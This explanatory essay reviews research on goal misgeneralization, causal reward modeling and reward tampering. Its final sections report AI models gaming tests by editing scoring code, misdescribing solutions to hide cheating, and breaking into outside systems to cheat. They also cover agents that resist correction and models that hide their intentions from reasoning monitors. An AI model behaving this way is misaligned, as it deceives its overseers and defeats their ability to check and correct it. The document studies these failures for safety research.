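If a few unusual levels can correct the goal an agent learns, training should concentrate on them. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) propose a way to do this without knowing the wrong goal in advance. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the wrong goal is also best for the right one. A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is best for the wrong goal scores more than C below the best possible score for the right goal.

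Suppose a mouse has to find cheese in a maze, and the cheese is in the top-left corner in 99% of training mazes. A mouse that always runs to that corner gets 99% of the possible reward. If training stops once the average reward is within 2% of the best possible, it may therefore produce this mouse, which gets no reward when the cheese is always elsewhere.

Minimax regret training instead judges the mouse on the levels where it falls furthest short of the best possible score, and the corner-running mouse fails this test completely. A mouse that comes within 2% of the best score even on its worst levels loses at most 2% on any mixture of levels, so changing how common each level is can't expose a wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove general versions of both results.

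In practice, a second program acts as an adversary. It draws levels from the ordinary generator, estimates the agent's regret on each, and saves those with the highest estimated regret for further training. A more flexible version also makes small edits to the saved levels.

Agents given ordinary training on random levels learned the wrong goal in the corner maze unless about 10% of the levels distinguished the right goal from the wrong one. In a similar maze, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1% was enough. With every version of the adversarial training, agents learned the right goal in the corner maze when 1% of levels were distinguishing. Agents trained with the editing version, when it was given the exact best score for each level, were robust in all three test environments at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

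The exact best score was available only because an ordinary algorithm can solve these small mazes. A more practical estimate is the highest score the agent has ever achieved on the level. In the third environment, where agents collect keys to open chests, the editing version with this estimate did worse than ordinary training. The agent seldom opened many chests by luck, so the estimate was probably too low and the adversary failed to select the levels that mattered.

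The adversary also can't amplify levels that never occur. Edits that could create distinguishing levels solved this problem in one set of tests, but someone still has to make sure the reward is correct in those levels, and a designer who never imagined cheese outside the corner may not have thought about what the mouse should do there.

### Search calls triggered by a tag

Language-model agents can learn similar shortcuts. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on 500 factual questions, which benefit from a web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which benefit from running code. They rewarded only its final answer. In one experiment, they put a meaningless web-index tag on every factual question and no mathematics problem. Two rules then fit the training data equally well: "search for factual questions" and "search when you see the tag".

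They tested the agent on the same school mathematics problems with and without the tag:

| Training | Searches without tag | Searches with tag | Correct without tag | Correct with tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.1% | 90.0% | 86.6% |
| No tags | 0.1% | 1.5% | 89.2% | 86.8% |
| Tag on factual questions | 0.9% | 40.1% | 84.4% | 83.0% |
| Tag, plus a penalty for needless searches | 0.2% | 0.2% | 88.8% | 92.8% |

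The tag made the agent search on about 40% of problems that didn't need a search. Accuracy fell by only 1.4 points, so a test that checked only final answers would have missed this behavior. The penalty was based on another language model's judgment of whether each tool call was necessary. Those judgments probably taught the agent not to search just because of the tag, since some tagged questions could be answered from memory.

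Putting tags that suggested programming on the mathematics problems did not produce a comparable increase in needless code. The researchers attribute this to competence, because the agent improved greatly on the factual questions during training but hardly at all on the mathematics. That comparison rests on only two tasks. The tag's meaning also mattered, since programming tags on the factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points.

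In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built a more extreme case. They first taught a small language model to answer multiple-choice questions in one of two roles. "Alice" answers questions labeled A and refuses those labeled B, while "Bob" does the opposite. Reinforcement learning on questions labeled A then raised accuracy on them from 40% to 63%, but lowered accuracy on the same questions labeled B from 40% to zero. The model still had the knowledge it needed to answer B questions, but training had selected the Alice role, and the rewards did not depend on how Alice treated those questions. The experiment shows that such a failure is possible, but not how often it arises when no one builds it in.

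An agent's goal can also shift during use. *Technical Report* (2025) evaluated goal drift in language-model agents that spent time on an intermediate task before returning to their assigned goal. The longer they spent on that task, the further their stated goals had moved from the assigned one. The maze agents of Langosco and colleagues similarly kept collecting keys after they had enough to open every chest, but they had learned that habit in training.

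### Missing evidence or poor inference?

When every training level has the coin at the end, only background knowledge could identify the right goal. Someone who has played other video games would guess that the coin matters. However, the search experiment shows that training may undo sensible initial behavior. Before training, the language model almost never searched the web for help with mathematics, with or without the tag, but rewarding its final answers taught it to do so.

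A better reasoner could at least notice that two goals fit its training and ask which one its designers meant. *Goal Misgeneralization* discusses a version of this idea, in which a system keeps track of several policies that fit its training and defers to people when those policies would lead to different actions. But so many policies may fit that the system asks constantly.

The mouse experiments are different because the training data often contained enough evidence to identify the right goal. If running to the corner fails in one percent of a million mazes, that is 10,000 mazes, far more than an ideal reasoner would need. Ordinary training still produced the wrong goal because those mazes barely affected the average score. The failure came from how training used the evidence, and changing the training objective corrected much of the failure.

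Evidence can also arrive too late to change what the agent does. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes an agent that had to visit colored spheres in an order it didn't know. It trained alongside a partner that visited them in the correct order, and it learned to follow that partner. When the researchers substituted a partner that took a wrong order, the agent kept following despite repeated penalties. Its inputs included its latest reward, so it had the information to detect that the partner was wrong, but it had never needed to use that information during training.

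The agent did far worse than one that moved at random because it was good at following. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) illustrates the general danger using an agent that plans with two learned models. One predicts what its actions will do, and the other predicts how much reward each outcome brings. Improving the model of actions normally makes the agent more capable. But if the reward model wrongly predicts a high reward for reaching the end of the level, the same improvement helps the agent get past more obstacles and reach the wrong place more reliably.

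## Reward hacking and causal models of the reward

Developers often have no formula for the reward they want, so they train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then train a chatbot to get higher scores from that model. The reward model can misgeneralize from the comparisons, giving higher scores to features such as length or flattery that accompany good answers without making them good. The chatbot can then learn to produce these features to raise its score, which is reward hacking.

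An agent can also hack its reward when it correctly understands how its score is produced. It may raise the score by manipulating the scoring process instead of doing the task.

### Preference learning in three robot tasks

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, by Jeremy Tien and colleagues, examines the first problem in simulations where the researchers know the true reward. A robot has to move the tip of its arm to a target, feed a patient with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a patient's arm. The researchers trained an expert on the true reward and made it act at random some of the time, to produce runs of varying quality. They then used the true reward to label the better run in each of 52,326 pairs. A network learned a reward r from these labels, on the usual assumption that the probability of preferring run B to run A is

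exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

So a run with a reward 2 points higher should win 88% of comparisons. Finally, they trained a new agent on the learned reward and compared it with one trained on the true reward.

| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new pairs | Success of agent trained on learned reward | Success of agent trained on true reward | Learned reward earned by each agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
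| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | 45.0 and 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | 277 and 124 |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | 16.6 and 10.3 |

The last column shows that the unsuccessful agents earned more of the learned reward than the successful ones did. The agents' training therefore worked, and the problem was the learned reward.

In the feeding task, nearly all the runs brought the spoon to the mouth from the front. Suppose the spoon is x centimeters in front of the mouth, with negative values behind it, and the true reward is −|x|. In runs where x falls from 30 to 0, a reward of −x fits equally well. But when the spoon is 20 centimeters behind the mouth, the true reward is −20, while −x gives +20. The network learned something close to −x, and the agent moved the spoon behind the patient's head. As with the coin beside the wall, more runs of the same kind would not have distinguished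 the two rewards.

### Irrelevant features, noise and hidden causes

The true reward in the reaching task depends only on the distance to the target and the effort used, but the network also received the arm's joint angles and speeds. Speed happened to correlate slightly with reward in the training runs, so the network gave it a small positive weight. The agent folded its arm and spun it much faster than in any training run, until the predicted reward for speed outweighed the penalty for missing the target. As Tien and colleagues removed irrelevant features, performance improved almost in proportion to the number removed. Removing them did not help in the feeding task, because the spoon's position does affect the reward and the network had learned the wrong relationship between the two.

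Noisy labels were similarly harmful. The researchers simulated people who choose partly at random, give less weight to early events, skip pairs in which both runs are bad, or make a mistake one time in ten. Agents trained on rewards learned from these labels did much worse, although the rewards remained accurate on test pairs. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse agents than others with 98.5%.

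Hiding a cause from the reward model can be just as harmful. When the reward model could not see the food on the spoon, success at feeding fell from 97% to 4%, because the agent brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food, so only the reward model needed that information. Scratching failed even with more data, perfect labels and no irrelevant features. It improved greatly only when the researchers added an input that recorded whether the robot had just scratched the itch. The network already had the measurements needed to compute this, but had not learned to combine them.

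The researchers also tried penalizing the agent for straying from the situations in the training runs. This made performance worse, because the agent exploited the penalty as well.

### How Crome alters the answers

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, try to give a reward model for chatbots the evidence that ordinary comparisons lack. Their method, Crome, works as follows:

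1. A language model lists the attributes that make an answer good, such as factual accuracy and relevance.
2. It rewrites existing answers to improve or worsen one attribute, changing as little else as possible. The reward model must rank the better version higher.
3. The program attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels each pair a tie.
4. It keeps the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or unsure, and trains on them together with the original comparisons.

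The third step trains the reward model to ignore irrelevant features without anyone having to name them. Suppose one answer about photosynthesis is longer than another, and the program attaches both to a question about tax law. Neither answers the question, but a reward model that favors length will score the longer one higher. If the scores differ by Δ, the loss for a tie is −½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)], where σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ)). The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 1.13 when they differ by 2, so training pushes the scores together.

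RewardBench measures how often a reward model picks the better of two answers. The table gives accuracy for the largest model in the study, which has nine billion parameters and compares the two answers directly. RRM is an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons.

| RewardBench category | Ordinary reward model | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.9% | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| Hard chat | 63.6% | 71.1% | 72.3% |
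| Safety | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
| Reasoning | 85.9% | 87.3% | 94.4% |
| Average | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |

Crome had the best average in all six combinations of base model and training method, though it did worse than RRM on hard chat in three of them. It was also better on 21 of 23 kinds of edits that preserve a text's meaning, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant code.

High accuracy on test pairs proved misleading in the robot tasks, so Crome also needs to be tested with a system that optimizes its reward. Srivastava and colleagues tested this only mildly, by having the reward model pick one of several answers written by a chatbot. With four answers to choose from, GPT-4 preferred Crome's pick in 28% of cases and the ordinary model's in 14%. With 32 answers, the figures were 45% and 22%. Crome won about two thirds of the cases where GPT-4 had a preference at both sizes, a solid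 advantage that did not grow with stronger selection. A chatbot trained to maximize the reward model's score can also produce answers unlike any in such a sample, just as the robot arm reached speeds that had not occurred in any training run.

### Penalties and separated representations

In the method from *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the developer names an irrelevant feature, such as length, and groups the answers by its value. The developer then adds a penalty when the reward model's outputs are distributed differently across the groups.

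This penalty can apply even to a correct reward model. Suppose 80% of long answers and 40% of short ones are right, and the model gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Long answers then average 0.8 and short ones 0.4, even though the model doesn't use length. A second version of the method reduces this problem by comparing groups within the preferred answers and, separately, within the rejected ones.

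To test for flattery, the researchers built training data in which 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones began with a phrase telling the user they were right. They trained a chatbot on each reward model and sampled 50 answers to each test question. With the ordinary reward model, the chatbot used the phrase in all 50 answers for 93% of the questions. The first version of the penalty lowered this to 63% and the second to 20%. But the second version reduced accuracy at classifying film reviews from about 74% to about 59%, while the first raised it to 88%. A developer would have to test both versions on each task.

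*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* presents CausalRM, which does not need anyone to name the irrelevant features. It splits the network's internal summary of an answer into two parts and computes the reward from only one. A second predictor is trained to predict people's preferences from the other part, while the summary is trained to make this predictor fail. The original summary must still be recoverable from the two parts together.

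CausalRM predicted preferences on mathematics problems slightly better than an ordinary reward model, with 70.1% accuracy compared with 67.9%. A chatbot trained with CausalRM solved 74.0% of the problems, compared with 67.8% for one trained with the ordinary model. Accuracy on preference pairs was a poor guide to how many problems the chatbots solved. InfoRM, a competing method, was right on 66.1% of pairs, only slightly below the ordinary model, but the chatbot trained with it solved just 48.0% of the problems, far fewer than before that training. CausalRM was also more robust to a stock opening phrase that the researchers had added mostly to preferred answers, losing 1.7 points of accuracy compared with 11.4 for the ordinary model.

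These results are better than the method's design would suggest. The training objective sorts features by whether they predict people's choices, and length or flattery may predict them well. If they do, keeping the second part uninformative pushes these features into the part that determines the reward. Limiting how much information that part can hold may remove some of them, but the objective does not distinguish causes from reliable correlates.

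| Method | Source of the distinction between causes and correlates | Did the researchers train a chatbot on the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Crome | A language model's list of quality attributes | No, only selection among sampled answers |
| Invariance penalty | A developer's choice of irrelevant feature | Yes |
| CausalRM | Which features predict the preference labels | Yes |

### Who decides what counts as a cause

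Each method therefore relies on a judgment about causes that the comparisons don't supply. In Crome, this judgment comes from the language model that lists the attributes and rewrites the answers. When the researchers used Gemma-3-27B for this instead of the stronger Gemini 2.0 Flash, Crome's lead over RRM fell from 5.3 points to 2.6. They reasonably take the remaining lead as a sign that the causal method matters beyond the language model's knowledge, but the drop suggests that this knowledge provides a good part of the gain.

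Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, set out assumptions under which ordinary comparisons would be enough to predict people's preferences between answers they have not seen:

- **Consistency:** the recorded choice is the one that the person would make when shown that pair.
- **No confounding:** the people who judge one kind of text do not differ in their preferences from those who judge another.
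- **Sufficiency:** a limited set of features captures everything about the texts that affects the reward.
- **Positivity:** every combination of those features can occur in the data.

Data companies collect from users can easily violate the second assumption, because people judge answers to questions they wrote themselves. For example, medical experts ask technical questions and like technical answers. A reward model may then attribute the preference for jargon to the technical question rather than to the expert who asked it.

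The fourth assumption can cause errors even when every feature affects the reward. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar defined a reward that gives a quarter of the weight to truthfulness and three quarters to following instructions, then varied how strongly the two correlated in training. With a training correlation of 0.6, the reward model was right on 67.8% of new pairs from the same source, but on only 59.7% of pairs in which the correlation was negative. When the two features were uncorrelated in training, accuracy on the negatively correlated pairs was 64.5%. The correlation in the full public data set they used, UltraFeedback, is 0.63.

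Crome trains on the same data set, and its rewrites address this problem by changing one attribute at a time. However, Crome labels the improved version as better because the language model was instructed to improve it, subject to a check, whereas an experiment would show people both versions and record which they chose. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend collecting data this way, with deliberate changes to particular features and random assignment of prompts. People's choices could then correct a wrong guess about what they value.

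### Diagrams of reward tampering

Even a reward model that judged answers perfectly would run on a computer that an agent might be able to affect. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies this possibility with causal influence diagrams. These are causal graphs with special symbols for an agent's decisions and the rewards it maximizes, and dotted arrows for the information available to the agent at each decision.

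An agent has an instrumental goal to bring about an event if it can do so and the event would increase its reward. This requires a directed path from one of its decisions, through the event, to a reward. In an ordinary task there are at least two such paths:

- **Intended:** action → state of the world → reward
- **Tampering:** action → reward function → reward

If a diagram has no path of the second kind, the agent has no instrumental goal to tamper, however capable it is. Such a path shows only that the goal is possible, because the effect along it may be zero.

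In the researchers' example, an agent on a grid should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. The reward function initially rewards rocks and penalizes diamonds by mistake. A user corrects it if the agent walks past, and the agent can also reach the settings and change them. Suppose the grid has one diamond and two rocks, each worth plus or minus 1, and the agent can push all three to the goal.

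| Agent | Behavior | Reward it receives per step | Reward the designers intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes whatever reward it will receive | Sets both objects to +1 and collects all three | 3 | −1 |
| Judges the future by its current reward function and foresees changes to it | Avoids the user and collects the rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Judges the future by its current reward function and ignores changes to it | Lets the user correct it and collects the diamond | 1 | 1 |
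| Treats the user's correction as evidence of the intended reward | Visits the user and collects the diamond | 1 | 1 |

The second agent gains nothing by rewarding itself for more objects, because its current reward function would not reward the result. But it foresees that a corrected version of itself would stop collecting rocks. This gives it a reason to resist correction, through a new causal path from its action to the later reward function to its later actions. The third agent differs only in leaving such changes out of its plans, so the second agent's extra foresight makes it worse by the designers' standard.

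The fourth agent can plan for corrections without resisting them, but it needs an assumption about how the user's feedback relates to what the user wants. It never observes the intended reward, so it cannot learn this relation from data, and the designer has to specify it. If the designer gets it wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative. The reward models depend on outside judgment in the same way. The agent might also seek information in harmful ways, such as interrogating the user.

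### Whether models know that the result is unwanted

Everitt and colleagues wrote that the agents of their time mostly could not tamper seriously. By 2025, agents were altering the code that scored them. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organization METR, describes this in tests of programming and AI research. OpenAI's o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks and more than 43 times as often on another. METR suggests that the model could see the whole scoring function in the second set, which made it easier to bypass. The tasks in that set were also harder, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of seeing the function. Some agents in CausalGame likewise exploited leaked information.

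After o3 planned one of these hacks, METR asked it ten times whether the plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its actions were acceptable. An answer given afterwards doesn't prove that the model weighed the user's intention when it acted. METR therefore also worked with OpenAI to examine the model's private reasoning, and found that it reasoned explicitly about the hacks.

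Telling o3 what the user wanted made little difference to how often it planned to hack. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces METR's figures for one task. Without an added instruction, o3 planned a hack in 80% of runs. The rate was 95% when it was asked to use methods the designer had probably intended, 80% when it was told not to cheat, and 70% when it was told not to reward hack. Each figure comes from 20 runs, so the differences could easily be chance. But o3 still planned hacks in most runs when told not to, so the lack of such an instruction can't be the main reason it hacked. METR knew of only one case in which human testers, who earned money for high scores, hacked in this way.

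A newer experiment separates the user's wishes from the score more directly, which is equivalent to moving the coin in the coin game. According to Rogero, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, trained o3 to hold particular beliefs about what users and developers wanted and what the grading program rewarded. When the two conflicted, the model strongly favored the grader, and this preference grew stronger later in its training.

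At least some models may not regard reward hacking as cheating. Rogero cites a benchmark in which 72% of hacking episodes included an explicit justification, and the benchmark's author suggests that models often present such exploits as legitimate problem-solving.

Hacking is now rare in some tests of the newest models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in 25 scenarios run by the safety company Gray Swan, GPT-6.2 Astra hacked 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. A low rate may mean that a model no longer aims for a high score at the user's expense, or that it recognizes a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tried to distinguish these explanations by adding a line to one task that identified it as part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34%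 to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell from 57% to 53%. The newer model can evidently avoid the shortcut when the prompt gives it reason to. The added line may have warned the model that someone was watching or hinted at the task's purpose, and peralice calls the result tentative. Fable 5.2 also misdescribed some of its solutions in ways that hid the cheating, which is harder to explain as a misunderstanding of the task.

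### When better causal knowledge makes hacking worse

None of these models needed to be taught about causation to recognize that changing a test differs from passing it. More causal knowledge would help a reward model give less credit to length, but it would also help an agent find more ways to influence its score. Whether the agent uses them depends on its goals. Rogero finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models hack more often. On one benchmark they hacked less, while in two other studies they generally hacked more, though each of those studies had one developer's models as an exception. The hacks have also become more sophisticated. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests they had been given.

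Knowledge of hacks can also affect what a model learns from being rewarded for them. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) told a model about ways to hack and then trained it on programming tasks that Anthropic uses in production. The model learned to hack, and also began to cooperate with malicious users and attempt sabotage. Safety training on chats then made it behave well in chat-like tests, but Rogero reports that the problems persisted in more complex tasks. Telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable worked better, though researchers do not fully understand why.

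An obvious remedy is to have a monitor watch for hacking and lower the reward when it finds any. In a causal influence diagram, this adds a path from the agent's action through the monitor's verdict to the reward. The agent can then avoid the penalty by not hacking or by hacking in ways the monitor misses, which becomes easier as the agent understands the monitor better. Rogero cites experiments in which models trained against a monitor of their reasoning hid their intentions and kept hacking. METR suggests using the monitor to find flaws in the scoring, then fixing them without punishing the model. Once a flaw is fixed, even an agent that understands the scoring perfectly cannot exploit it, but the monitor or a person has to notice the flaw first.
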